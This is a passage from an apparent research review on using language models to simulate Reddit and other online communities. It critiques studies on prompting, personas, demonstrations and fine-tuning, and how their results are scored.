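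- **Wrong community norm:** the model misjudges what the subreddit rewards, for example by dismissing an inside joke in a gaming forum as irrelevant.
- **More effort is better:** it treats short or obvious comments as poor ones.
- **Missing thread context:** it finds a reply unclear because the reply depends on text that the prompt leaves out.
- **Evidence bar mismatch:** it demands too much or too little evidence, especially in science and question forums.
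- **Humour and sarcasm:** it takes a joke literally or dismisses it.
- **Profanity penalty:** it marks down swearing that the community accepts.

Adding the parent comment directly addresses the third type of error and should help with some jokes, but it does little for a model that applies the wrong standard. Standards differed across the subreddits. In the XGBoost models, friendly and supportive language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in advice forums, but counted against a comment in gaming, science and politics. An earlier version of the paper listed a seventh type, voting noise, which no prompt about the text could correct because the comments' scores probably depended on timing or visibility.

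### Does the test show that prompting can't close the gap?

Goyal and colleagues conclude that prompting can't replace training on a community's own data. The gap between 0.58 and 0.74 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the encoders were scored on a probability for each comment and the prompted models on an answer of HIGH or LOW.

*The Language of Approval* (2025), from the same research group, uses the area under the curve (AUROC) because it measures ranking and doesn't depend on a cut-off. That advantage disappears with yes-or-no answers, because the model has already applied its own cut-off. In the earlier example, the four comments had scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which gave an AUROC of 0.75. If the model answers HIGH only above 0.95, it answers LOW to all four, so every pairing is a tie and the AUROC falls to 0.5, even though the model's ordering of the comments hasn't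 changed.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Let t be the share of valued comments that a model labels HIGH and f the share of other comments that it labels HIGH. With equal numbers of each,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{F1} = \frac{2t}{1 + t + f}.$$

GPT-4o's scores of 0.58 and 0.41 with the basic prompt imply that t is about 0.29 and f about 0.13. If the model's underlying scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, graded answers would have given an AUROC of about 0.66. The same calculation for the prompt with the list of values gives 0.67. On this estimate, the yes-or-no format accounts for about half of the gap between GPT-4o and ModernBERT.

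These figures also put GPT-4o's false-negative rate at about 71%, somewhat below the reported 80%. GPT-5-mini's figures imply 88%.

The fine-tuned Gemma's AUROC of 0.65 may come from graded scores, although the paper describes only HIGH and LOW outputs. If it came from yes-or-no answers, t would have to be at least 0.30 and F1 at least 0.46, but an early version of the paper gives an F1 of 0.42. If Gemma's scores were graded, GPT-4o might have matched its AUROC by giving graded answers too.

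The wording of the prompt probably made the models more cautious too. It referred to the top 5% of comments, but half the comments in the test were in the top 5%. Suppose a comment has features that are four times as common among valued comments as among the others. A real subreddit has 5 comments in the valued group for every 70 in the other, so the odds that this one is valued are 4 × 5/70, or about 0.29. That is a probability of 22%, so the sensible answer is LOW. In the test set, the groups are the same size, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the sensible answer is HIGH. The fine-tuned models could learn the even split from their training data, but the basic prompt didn't include it.

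There is also no score for Gemma or Qwen before fine-tuning, so comparing a fine-tuned Gemma with a prompted GPT-4o mixes the effect of training with differences between two companies' models. An untuned Gemma might well have scored below GPT-4o, in which case training helped more than the comparison suggests. The amount of data also differed, since the most informative prompt contained three labelled comments, while each adapter was trained on about 4,000.

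The ranking of the models doesn't depend on defining a valued comment as one in the top 5%. With a cutoff of 10% or 1%, all the scores shifted, but ModernBERT still came first, followed by logistic regression, Gemma and GPT-4o. However, the whole benchmark uses a single random seed and votes cast several years before any of the prompted models existed. The experiment is good evidence that a few thousand labelled comments are more useful than a description of the community, but it doesn't establish how well the best possible prompt would do.

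A newer model given more context also has plenty of room to improve on a related task. PluRule tests whether a model can tell comments that break a subreddit's rules from ones that don't, and name the rule broken. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) lists a score of 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort and the best full-context prompt. It gives no comparable score without context, so the figure can't show how much the context contributed.

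### How much of the thread is useful?

If a parent comment helps, the rest of the thread might help more. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested one form of this idea on r/science. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, recreate comments by particular users. Every prompt contained the post's title and body, the chain of comments leading to the target comment, and earlier comments by the same author. One version also included the replies that came afterwards.

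Including those later replies made almost no difference, even though they should be informative. If the next person writes "Do you have a source for that?", for example, the missing comment probably made a factual claim. Classifiers checked whether each generated comment expressed the same emotions as the real one. Averaged over six emotions, agreement was 0.822 without the later replies and 0.817 with them. For emotions clearly present in the real comment, agreement was 0.611 without them and 0.593 with them. Agreement on formality and on whether the comment was a question or a statement changed just as little. With a model this old, the result may reflect a poor ability to use long prompts more than a lack of information in the replies.

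Jain and colleagues also conclude that Gemini expressed too little joy and too much anger, but their statistics suggest the opposite. They define each difference as the real value minus the generated one, and the test statistic is about −30 for joy and 43 for anger. This would mean that the generated comments were more joyful and less angry than the real ones.

The separate effects of a post's title, body, date and score remain unclear, because these experiments don't vary them one at a time. Wen and colleagues, for instance, included the headline and article text in every prompt. Adding the parent's score might improve predictions of a comment's votes without the model learning anything about what the community likes, because that score also indicates how many people were reading that part of the thread.

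### Adding the author's past comments

Adding an author's history to the prompt changes the target from a community to one of its members, but it could still improve the match with the whole community. If a researcher samples authors in proportion to their activity and the model follows each author's history, the simulated comments should include the minority views that a single community label leaves out. This works only if the model reproduces dissenters' views as accurately as those of other members.

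Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, tested this on two subreddits from the 2016 American presidential election, r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton. They chose users who had commented in both 2015 and 2016: 387 from r/The_Donald, with 5,488 comments in 2016, and 100 from r/HillaryClinton, with 5,220. GPT-4 Turbo was given the post and the thread preceding one of the 2016 comments, and was asked to write that comment as its author would.

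The researchers varied the information about the author in the prompt, using either all of the author's comments from 2015 with the texts they replied to, an invented comment supporting the forum's candidate, an invented comment attacking that candidate, or nothing. GPT-4 then classified every real and generated comment as for, neutral towards or against the candidate, and rated its sentiment and whether its language was violent. The researchers averaged the results over five runs.

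Without the author's history, GPT-4 wrote mostly neutral comments, with a slight lean towards each forum's candidate. The prompt template didn't name the subreddit, so the model had to pick up that lean from the thread. Only 1.8% of its comments in the Trump forum opposed Trump, and 0.6% in the Clinton forum opposed Clinton.

With real histories, the share of supportive comments rose and opposing comments almost disappeared, even though 22.3% of the histories in the Trump forum and 11.0% in the Clinton forum opposed the candidate. The real comments GPT-4 was meant to recreate were mostly neutral, so adding the histories may have moved the simulated communities further from the real ones on this measure.

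The invented histories showed the same imbalance. A supportive history made more than half of the comments supportive, while a hostile one made fewer than 30% hostile. Cirulli and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training as a helpful assistant makes it less likely to disagree, or that dissent is harder to write because it requires a counterargument. In every condition, at most about 1% of the generated comments contained violent language.

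However, the invented histories don't fit 2016, when Trump hadn't yet been president. The pro-Trump one asks for him "back" and praises the economy under him, and the anti-Trump one criticises his time in office. GPT-4 may have toned down its replies because these comments clashed with the thread. This can't explain why dissent was missing with real histories. But GPT-4 was also the judge in every condition, with no reported check by human annotators, so it may have misread sarcastic or indirect opposition as neutral.

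The generated comments also differed from real ones in ways that the researchers couldn't see by reading samples. The researchers converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The real and generated comments formed separate clusters, and a simple classifier using each user's average embedding identified about 99% of the real users. Including real histories didn't clearly make simulated users resemble their originals. Prompts with a real history and prompts with no history both produced a closer resemblance than prompts with an invented history.

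### Does a history describe the author or the format?

A user's past comments show both what that person thinks and how people write on the platform. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) make it possible to estimate how much each contributes. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, to predict the latest reply of each of 650 English-speaking users of X, formerly Twitter. One version of the prompt contained no information about the user. The others added a biography that another model had inferred from the user's past replies, up to 29 of those replies, or both.

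They ran each version on the original model and on a copy fine-tuned on replies by 3,800 other users. The table shows the average distance between the embeddings of the predicted and real replies, where lower is better. It also shows the length of the predicted replies relative to the real ones.

| Information about the user | Distance, original model | Length | Distance, fine-tuned model | Length |
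|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 4.4 | 0.418 | 1.0 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 4.9 | 0.407 | 0.9 |
| Past replies | 0.428 | 1.1 | 0.399 | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.420 | 1.1 | 0.397 | 1.0 |

Past replies reduced the original model's distance by 0.187, but the fine-tuned model's by only 0.019. Even with no information about the user, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original model with both the biography and the replies. None of these users was in the fine-tuned model's training data, so the past replies probably helped the original model mostly by showing what replies on X generally look like, including how short they are. The biography described opinions and habits but gave no examples, and with it the original model's replies were still almost five times too long.

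The remaining 0.019 is a better estimate of what a history reveals about the individual, at least for this model and measure. The original model's output stabilized once the history included about five past replies. The fine-tuned model's word choice kept getting closer to the user's as the history grew towards 29 replies, so a longer history might reveal more.

Schwager and colleagues recommend using other people's replies when a user's own are unavailable, but none of their four conditions tests this. Testing with a stranger's history would directly separate the effect of seeing the format from the effect of knowing about the user, because such a history shows the format but contains nothing about the target user. *BluePrint* (2025), a dataset from the social network Bluesky, fills the prompt with posts from a cluster of users who behave like the target. This kind of history describes a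 group, so it is closer to what a researcher studying a subreddit needs.

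## Wording, layout and reasoning instructions

Two prompts with the same facts about a community can produce different answers because a model also responds to how the facts are written. To measure this, an experimenter keeps the community, the post and the question fixed and changes only how the prompt presents them. Here is one prompt about r/personalfinance written four ways.

| Form | Prompt |
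|---|---|
| Question put to a member | Which subreddit do you belong to? I belong to r/personalfinance. A post there, "Card or index fund?", reads "I have savings but owe money at 24%." Should the poster pay off the card first, yes or no? |
| First-person biography | I belong to r/personalfinance. I have just read a post there, "Card or index fund?", which reads "I have savings but owe money at 24%." Should the poster pay off the card first, yes or no? My answer is |
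| Instruction to portray a member | Pretend you belong to r/personalfinance. A post there, "Card or index fund?", reads "I have savings but owe money at 24%." Should the poster pay off the card first, yes or no? |
| Labelled fields | Community: r/personalfinance. Title: Card or index fund? Post: I have savings but owe money at 24%. Task: Should the poster pay off the card first, yes or no? |

"Pretend you belong" tells the model to answer as a member. The labelled fields don't specify a role, so the model may answer as a member, as an observer predicting what members would say, or as an assistant giving its own advice.

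The position of the community's name in the prompt can also matter. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) cites evidence that how well models use a piece of information depends on where it appears in the prompt. The name comes early in all four versions, so a long post would put it far from the final question.

Each form also resembles different documents from training. "I belong to r/personalfinance" looks like something a member wrote, while "Community: r/personalfinance" looks like a database record, so the model may express different views depending on which one the prompt uses.

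The last difference is how the researcher extracts an answer. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, distinguishes three approaches: reading the probabilities the model gives to each option as its next word, restricting the reply to the listed options, and letting the model write freely before classifying the text. The biography stops where "yes" or "no" would naturally come next. But after the instruction to portray a member, the model might begin with "Well, at 24%", and the next-word probabilities of "yes" and "no" would then be a poor guide to its eventual answer.

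*Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared eight methods of extracting a model's answers, using ten open-weight models and four datasets of political attitudes, and found significant differences between the methods. It advises against next-word probabilities and recommends trying restricted replies first.

### Tests on simulated groups

The most thorough comparison of prompt forms, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025), concerns demographic groups. It reviewed 47 papers that simulate people with language models. Thirty gave the model a role ("You are a Hispanic woman"), 14 described a person in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and four used an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about its identity. The papers signalled identity in plain words, in labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"), or through a title and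 surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

Combining the three roles with the three signals gives nine prompt types. Lutz and colleagues wrote each type in two phrasings and had five open-weight models answer 100 American survey questions as members of eight groups defined by race and gender. They measured the Wasserstein distance between each model's answers and the real group's. The table shows the average change in that distance, where a negative number means a closer match.

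| Model | Interview instead of direct role | Labelled categories instead of plain words | Second phrasing instead of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.019 | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −0.013 | −0.002 | −0.006 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.009 | 0.001 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.006 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The interview improved the match significantly in every model except Llama-3.3-70B, and by more than rephrasing did. But the gains are small on a scale where random answers score 0.25. Gemma and the larger Llama did no better than random answers under most prompts, so Gemma's gain has little practical value. The larger Llama usually identified a group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option.

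It is also doubtful that the interview layout itself produced the gain. The interviewer's questions about race and gender listed the alternatives, such as "White, Black, Asian or Hispanic". The direct prompts and the interviews that gave only a name had no such list. In OLMo-2-7B, the best-matching model, the interview reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the question listed the groups, but left it at 0.14 when the persona gave a name. The list may therefore have helped by showing the model which other groups to distinguish the persona from. A researcher could test this for subreddits by asking "Do you belong to r/Liberal or r/Conservative?" in one version and "Which subreddit do you belong to?" in another.

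Labelled categories hardly affected the survey answers but greatly changed free text. Lutz and colleagues asked OLMo-2-32B in English how an imagined Hispanic person would describe themselves. When the prompt identified the person in plain words, 98.8% of the replies were in another language, compared with 2.3% when it used labelled categories. A prompt format that seems harmless in a multiple-choice test can therefore distort simulated comments.

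The interview also had a drawback in free text, where it made some models more likely to drop the role and answer as an AI assistant. Gemma did this in every reply for certain groups. The researchers removed such replies before measuring stereotypes, so Gemma's good results with the interview cover only the replies that stayed in character.

The first three forms in the opening table descend from Santurkar and colleagues, whose steering score kept the best of the three on each question:

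$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \max_{f} A_f(q),$$

where Q is the set of questions and A_f(q) is the match on question q with form f. Taking the maximum hides differences between forms and can create a gain where none exists. Suppose the three forms score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on one question, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 on the next, and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 on a third. Each form averages 0.8, but S is 0.9. If the unsteered model also averages 0.8, steering seems to add 0.1 although no single form improves on it. Some of the modest improvement that Santurkar and colleagues reported may have this origin.

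### Labelled fields in recent work

Researchers now often use labelled fields, largely for convenience. The survey prompts in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* contain an instruction to play a real person, that person's attributes, the question with its options, and a fixed reply format that lets a program read every model's answers in the same way. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) keeps the persona in a separate part of the prompt so that adding it doesn't change the order or layout of the answer options. In a community prompt, the same design lets an experimenter replace the Community field without changing any other words.

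A fair test of whether fields also improve the match must keep the facts identical. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), one prompt lists a person's sex, age, education and income, while another contains a biography of 120 to 150 words that a model wrote from those four facts. The biography adds an invented name, hobbies and a most memorable experience, so a difference in results could come from these invented details rather than the layout. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, avoid this by writing the same employee profile once as a list of fields and once as a paragraph.

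In pilot runs of a Lithuanian workplace survey for their study of 37 models, several models tended to choose the middle of the scale until the researchers added a sentence telling them to use its full range and not to give socially desirable answers. Translating the whole prompt into English changed the answers by an average of 0.26 points per question, mostly on five-point scales.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

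The best-known evidence of sensitivity to format comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). Changing only the formatting of prompts with a few worked examples made the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B vary by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones were still sensitive, and a format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

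Later work attributes much of this variation to the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates when scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. When another model judged whether each written answer was correct, the standard deviation across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Gemma-2's written answers were usually correct, even with templates that had produced low accuracy under the first method.

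Average accuracy can stay stable even when answers to single questions change. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was right with some templates and wrong with others on 27% of the questions, and on 48% of a set of difficult science questions. Rewording a prompt may therefore change the model's judgments of particular posts without changing a community's overall profile.

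Opinion questions may also be more sensitive to wording than factual ones. If a rewording doubles the odds of "yes", the probability of that answer rises from 98% to 99% on a factual question the model is nearly sure of, but from 50% to 67% on a tax question where it is evenly split. Nobody can correct the shift on the tax question by checking against a right answer, because neither opinion is wrong.

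The nearest recent evidence comes from tasks involving choices or preferences. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a model to reword dilemmas such as whether to shelter a watercolour or a dog in a raincoat from the rain. Across the 262 rewordings that passed two checks, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living subject first. *EconEvals* (2025) found that changing people's names in a prompt had a relatively small effect on six models' measured patience. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented, but the figures it quotes come from older models such as Llama 2. Average answers have probably become more stable, though none of these experiments measured a match with a community's views.

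### Reasoning instructions and lists of values

An instruction to reason step by step, or to consider a list of human values, adds no facts about the community. It may still change how readily a model answers "yes" without improving its judgement of which comments deserve a "yes". In this invented example, the numbers are the model's probabilities that the community values each comment, and the model answers HIGH ("yes") when the probability is above 0.5.

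| Comment | Valued by the community? | Basic prompt | With a list of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| B | No | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| C | Yes | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| D | Yes | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| E | No | 0.10 | 0.35 |

With the basic prompt, the model answers HIGH only to A. It finds one valued comment and misses two, so F1 is 2/(2 + 0 + 2) = 0.50. Adding the list of values raises every probability by 0.25, and the model now answers HIGH to A, B, C and D. It finds all three valued comments, with one false alarm, and F1 rises to 6/(6 + 1 + 0) = 0.86. But the order of the comments hasn't changed. A valued comment still ranks above one that isn't valued in four of the six pairings, so AUROC remains 0.67. The researcher could have got the same F1 with the basic prompt by lowering the cut-off to 0.25.

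In the tests by Goyal and colleagues, including Schwartz's list of values in the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 but not its AUROC. By the formulas given earlier for yes-or-no answers, the model's approval rate rose by similar amounts for both groups of comments, from about 27% to 37% for valued comments and from about 15% to 27% for the others. One likely reason is that the prompt has the model look for values in the comment that the community might share. Most comments express some concern for others or some independence of mind, so the model can usually find a reason to approve.

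But that AUROC was calculated from yes-or-no answers, so it also depends on the cut-off. In the invented example, AUROC calculated from the HIGH and LOW labels alone would rise from 0.67 to 0.75 with no change in the ordering. To distinguish a change of cut-off from better judgement, researchers need a probability or graded score for each comment.

The layout of the reply also weakens the test of reasoning. The step-by-step prompt asks for reasoning before the verdict, but its reply template puts the verdict first. Models generate text in order, so if GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed the template, their written reasoning could not have influenced their verdicts. The order matters less for GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it starts its reply.

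Newer models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can set how much a model reasons before replying. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė varied this setting on six models and compared the resulting change in survey answers with the change from running the same prompt again. The change from the reasoning setting clearly exceeded this random variation only for GPT-5.4, and weakly exceeded it for Claude Opus 4.7. The comparison measures only how far the answers moved, so it doesn't show whether extra reasoning brought them closer to those of real employees.

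### The paraphrase noise floor

If harmless rewording can change a score, a researcher who adds a community label or a parent comment has to show that the effect is larger than the effect of rewording. The usual measure is the standard deviation of the score across paraphrases:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(m_i - \bar m)^2}.$$

Here k is the number of paraphrases, m_i is the match with the community under paraphrase i, and m̄ is the average match. Suppose five wordings of a prompt without the parent comment give AUROCs of 0.58, 0.61, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.64. The average is 0.60 and s is about 0.027. If one wording of a prompt with the parent comment then scores 0.63, the apparent gain of 0.03 is barely larger than s, and one of the wordings without the parent comment scored higher, at 0.64.

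A better design adds the parent comment to each of the five wordings. If the scores become 0.61, 0.65, 0.62, 0.60 and 0.67, the gains are 0.03, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03. The average gain is again 0.03, but the standard deviation of the gains is 0.007, so the gain is much larger than its variation across wordings. Comparing each wording with itself removes the advantage that some wordings have whether or not the context is included.

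Measuring a model's sensitivity to wording requires paraphrasing the prompt, because repeated runs of one prompt don't test it. A model set to always choose its most probable answer may give the same answer in every run and still change it when the wording changes. Lutz and colleagues used two phrasings, which is enough to reveal a problem but gives only a rough estimate of s.

The paraphrases should also differ only in wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts that ask models to grade text, and at first found that models agreed more closely when the prompt gave stricter instructions about the reply format. This correlation nearly vanished among prompts written specifically to vary that strictness, which suggests that other differences between the prompts had produced it. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format works depends on the model, so a noise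 floor measured on one model may not hold for another.

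## Putting the community's own statements in the prompt

A prompt can also contain text that members of the community wrote, usually as demonstrations, which are questions followed by the community's answers. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, a 2024 paper on making a model act as an assistant without training, found that the examples in a prompt affected the result more than the standing instructions or format did.

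### How demonstrations work

Suppose a researcher wants to know how r/personalfinance would answer "Should I sell my index fund to buy a car?"

1. The researcher collects questions from the forum with replies that members approved of.
2. A program converts every stored question, and the new one, into an embedding and ranks the stored questions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more. With only two, a new question at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a stored question at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 to one at (1, 0).
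3. The researcher puts the highest-ranked questions and their replies in the prompt, before the new question.
4. The model answers.

A label can only draw on what the model learned in pretraining, whereas demonstrations add evidence in the prompt. Recent comments could show a change of opinion since pretraining, such as the shift on marijuana taxes in the earlier r/Conservative example. They could also convey the views of a group absent from the pretraining data, such as the users of a company's internal forum. But the model combines the comments with its existing associations, so they may only partly correct an outdated picture.

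### A test on 30 pairs of subreddits

The most direct test is *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025). The team chose 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as r/Parenting and r/childfree, across 19 domains. They collected posts and comments from 2024, partly to limit overlap with the models' pretraining data. They used software to sort each pair's comments by topic, then kept up to 20 topics per pair on which each subreddit had at least 200 comments. This left 347 topics.

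GPT-4o wrote both the demonstrations and the test. For each topic, it received 50 comments from each subreddit, with the subreddit names replaced by "r/A" and "r/B" to discourage it from using what it already knew. It wrote three open questions with a short answer for each community, then two multiple-choice questions with four options each, and marked each community's choice. Four rounds with different comments gave each community 12 demonstrations per topic. The team reports 5,552 multiple-choice items, counting each question once per community. That equals 347 topics × 8 questions × 2 communities, which is the total before the team discarded unclear items, so the number used was probably a little lower.

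Thirteen models answered the questions with five kinds of prompt:

- the question alone
- 12 of the community's demonstrations on other topics
- the subreddit's name
- the 12 demonstrations on the question's own topic
- those 12 demonstrations and the name

For nearly all the models, on-topic demonstrations worked better than off-topic demonstrations or the question alone. Both kinds of demonstration show the community's general outlook and the format of its answers, so the advantage of on-topic over off-topic demonstrations must come from material close to the question.

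Adding the subreddit's name reportedly helped further, especially for the Qwen and Llama models, but the published prompt templates make this result uncertain. The template captioned as demonstrations alone contains the name, and the one captioned as demonstrations plus name doesn't. If the captions are swapped, the name helped, but if they are correct, these models did better without it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest with the name alone. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that Claude may have learned more about particular subreddits in pretraining. That would not explain why relevant demonstrations failed to improve on the score with the name, though it would explain why that score was high. The wording may have contributed, since the name prompt describes the model as representing the subreddit, while the demonstration prompts call for the option that fits the examples.

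DeepSeek-V3 did badly with every prompt, which the team attributes to pretraining mostly on languages other than English. That explanation seems doubtful, because a version of the same model picked communities' preferred replies more accurately than any of the other 16 models on the Reddit test built by Lin and Wei.

Scores also varied by domain. The best models exceeded 70% on diet, religion and self-improvement, while music and technology were hard for all of them. The widest gap between models was on abortion, where Qwen-2.5-32B scored 0.812 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.281. But this domain has only two shared topics and therefore at most 32 items. With 32 items, the two scores correspond to 26 and 9 correct answers, and the higher score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

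### Are the models really 16 points behind people?

The paper's summary says that the best models reached about 65%, compared with 81% for human experts. These figures aren't on the same scale. The human figure appears to be a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which measures agreement between GPT-4o's labels and the combined judgement of four annotators. Kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

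where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected from guessing. The annotators chose between two options, so if guessing succeeds half the time, a kappa of 0.815 means about 91% raw agreement. The models chose among four options. With p_e = 0.25, their 65% is a kappa of about 0.53.

The corrected gap is therefore wider than 16 points, but the annotators had an easier task. They had two fewer options to rule out, and the team dropped their answers about unfamiliar subreddits. In the earlier check by He and colleagues, which used four options, annotators agreed with GPT-4o only 50% to 75% of the time. A score of 65% against labels like these may be close to what a well-informed person would get. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

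A larger problem is that GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations and the test questions together. For each question, three of the 12 on-topic demonstrations came from the same 50 comments and the same GPT-4o reply as the question itself. One of these may nearly give away the answer, and the model could then get it right just by reading the prompt carefully. Testing with only the other nine would show how much of the gain depends on this overlap.

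### The same demonstrations used for training

Chen, He and colleagues also used the demonstrations to fine-tune five of the smaller models, training every weight and making a separate copy for each community. The table shows the reported accuracies.

| Model | Demonstrations in the prompt | Fine-tuned on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.607 | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.555 | 0.509 |
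| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.340 | 0.377 |

Qwen-2.5-7B did about equally well with training or with examples in its prompt. Only the smallest Llama clearly gained more from training, perhaps because it made poor use of the examples.

This comparison is better controlled than most because both routes start from the same models and use largely the same data, so neither the choice of model nor the source of the data can explain why one route did better. In the test by Goyal and colleagues, the two routes differed in both the models and the amount of data.

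The two routes still gave the model different information when it answered. The prompted model saw exactly the 12 demonstrations on the right topic, while the fine-tuned model saw none and had to rely on what it had retained from training on all the topics. The fine-tuning data also included extra pairs on topics that only one of the two subreddits discussed. The fine-tuned model's test prompt left out the community's name, though this matters less when each copy has trained on only one community.

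The training was also very light. The copy for r/AskWomen, for example, was trained on 210 question-answer pairs. Two passes in batches of eight come to just over 50 updates, and the learning rate was low. The team suggests there was too little data to train the weights fully. The result therefore supports prompting when a researcher has a couple of hundred demonstrations and can find the relevant ones, but it doesn't show which method would work better with thousands.

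### Summaries compared with raw conversation

Lin and Wei mainly gave models a GPT-4o-written profile of each community instead of demonstrations. One part summarised the subreddit's identity and values from its 50 most upvoted posts. The other used a thread's top 20 comments to describe the thread's style, structure and range of opinion. Their benchmark has 12,149 items from 6,919 communities, dated from December 2020 to September 2025. Its four tasks are to pick the reply a community preferred, predict how upvotes were divided among the replies, write a reply in the community's style, and identify a community from its preferences.

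The table shows four of the 17 models. The writing score is a rating calculated from wins and losses against other models, as in chess.

| Model | Preferred reply (accuracy) | Vote shares (JSD) | Vote order (Kendall's τ) | Community identified (accuracy) | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.403 | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.823 | 206 |
| GPT-4o | 0.386 | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.843 | 256 |
| Grok-4 | 0.373 | 0.114 | 0.168 | 0.822 | 479 |
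| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.315 | 0.113 | 0.009 | 0.292 | 812 |

With four replies per question on average, random guessing would pick the preferred one about 25% of the time, so even the best model's 40% is a weak result. The models identified communities much more accurately, but mostly from the subject matter. Without the vote shares, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%.

DeepSeek-R1's results show how a model can match a community's style without predicting its preferences. R1 had the highest writing score of all 17 models, yet its ordering of replies was almost unrelated to the real one. The judges were told to consider only style and tone, so a reply could win with the wrong opinion. R1's low JSD doesn't show that it predicted preferences either, because splitting the votes almost evenly would also give a low JSD when real votes are widely spread. R1 writes out its reasoning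 before answering, so some of its failures may have occurred because the limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) cut it off before it answered.

Lin and Wei also varied the information about the community. Models did better with GPT-4o's summary than with basic facts about the subreddit, and better still with raw conversation. This suggests that summaries lose useful details, such as which arguments members find tiresome. But the candidate replies are Reddit comments too, and Lin and Wei don't describe removing them, or responses to them, from the raw conversation. If a response such as "best answer here" remained, the model could infer the votes without understanding the community.

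Accuracy was lower for subreddits with fewer subscribers, even though every community had a profile. Short profiles may not make up for a lack of pretraining data on small communities. But small subreddits also cast fewer votes, which makes the reference answers noisier and would lower any model's score. The claim that demonstrations can serve little-known communities still needs to be tested with members' own statements and with reference answers that are equally reliable for large and small groups.

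In another experiment, Lin and Wei predicted individuals' survey answers in ten subject areas. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on their Reddit data usually worked better than putting past statements by demographically similar people in the prompt, although the statements worked better on social inequality. Combining the two did not consistently improve the predictions. Unlike STEER-BENCH, this experiment used different data for each method, so the method alone may not explain the difference in results.

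### Choosing examples that reveal the group's norms

Similarity search finds examples on the right topic, but some of them may reveal little about the group. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, address this by having several group members rate several possible replies to each stored question, then calculating two measures, stability and contrast. Stability is the negative of the variance in members' ratings of each reply, averaged over the replies, so it is high when members agree about each reply. Contrast is the variance in each member's ratings across the replies, averaged over members, so it is high when members clearly prefer some replies to others.

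Suppose two members rate replies P and Q from 1 to 5.

| Stored question | First member (P, Q) | Second member (P, Q) | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | −4 | 4 |
| C | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

Only question A reveals a strong preference that both members share. They disagree completely about B and are indifferent to C. The method combines these measures with d, the distance in meaning between the new question x and a stored question x′:

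$$\bar d(x,x') = w_d\, d(x,x') + w_s\, g_{\text{stability}}(x') + w_c\, g_{\text{contrast}}(x') + b.$$

For each group, a regression fits the weights w and the constant b so that the total predicts how much the group's ratings for a stored question differ from its ratings for a new one. The program then retrieves the stored questions with the lowest totals.

The researchers recruited 544 Americans to rate replies to questions about values and controversies. These participants were in four groups, defined by party and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. Other participants then rated new replies from GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The table shows how much the demonstrations changed the ratings of GPT-4o's replies, compared with replies written without them.

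| Group | Similarity alone | Spica |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
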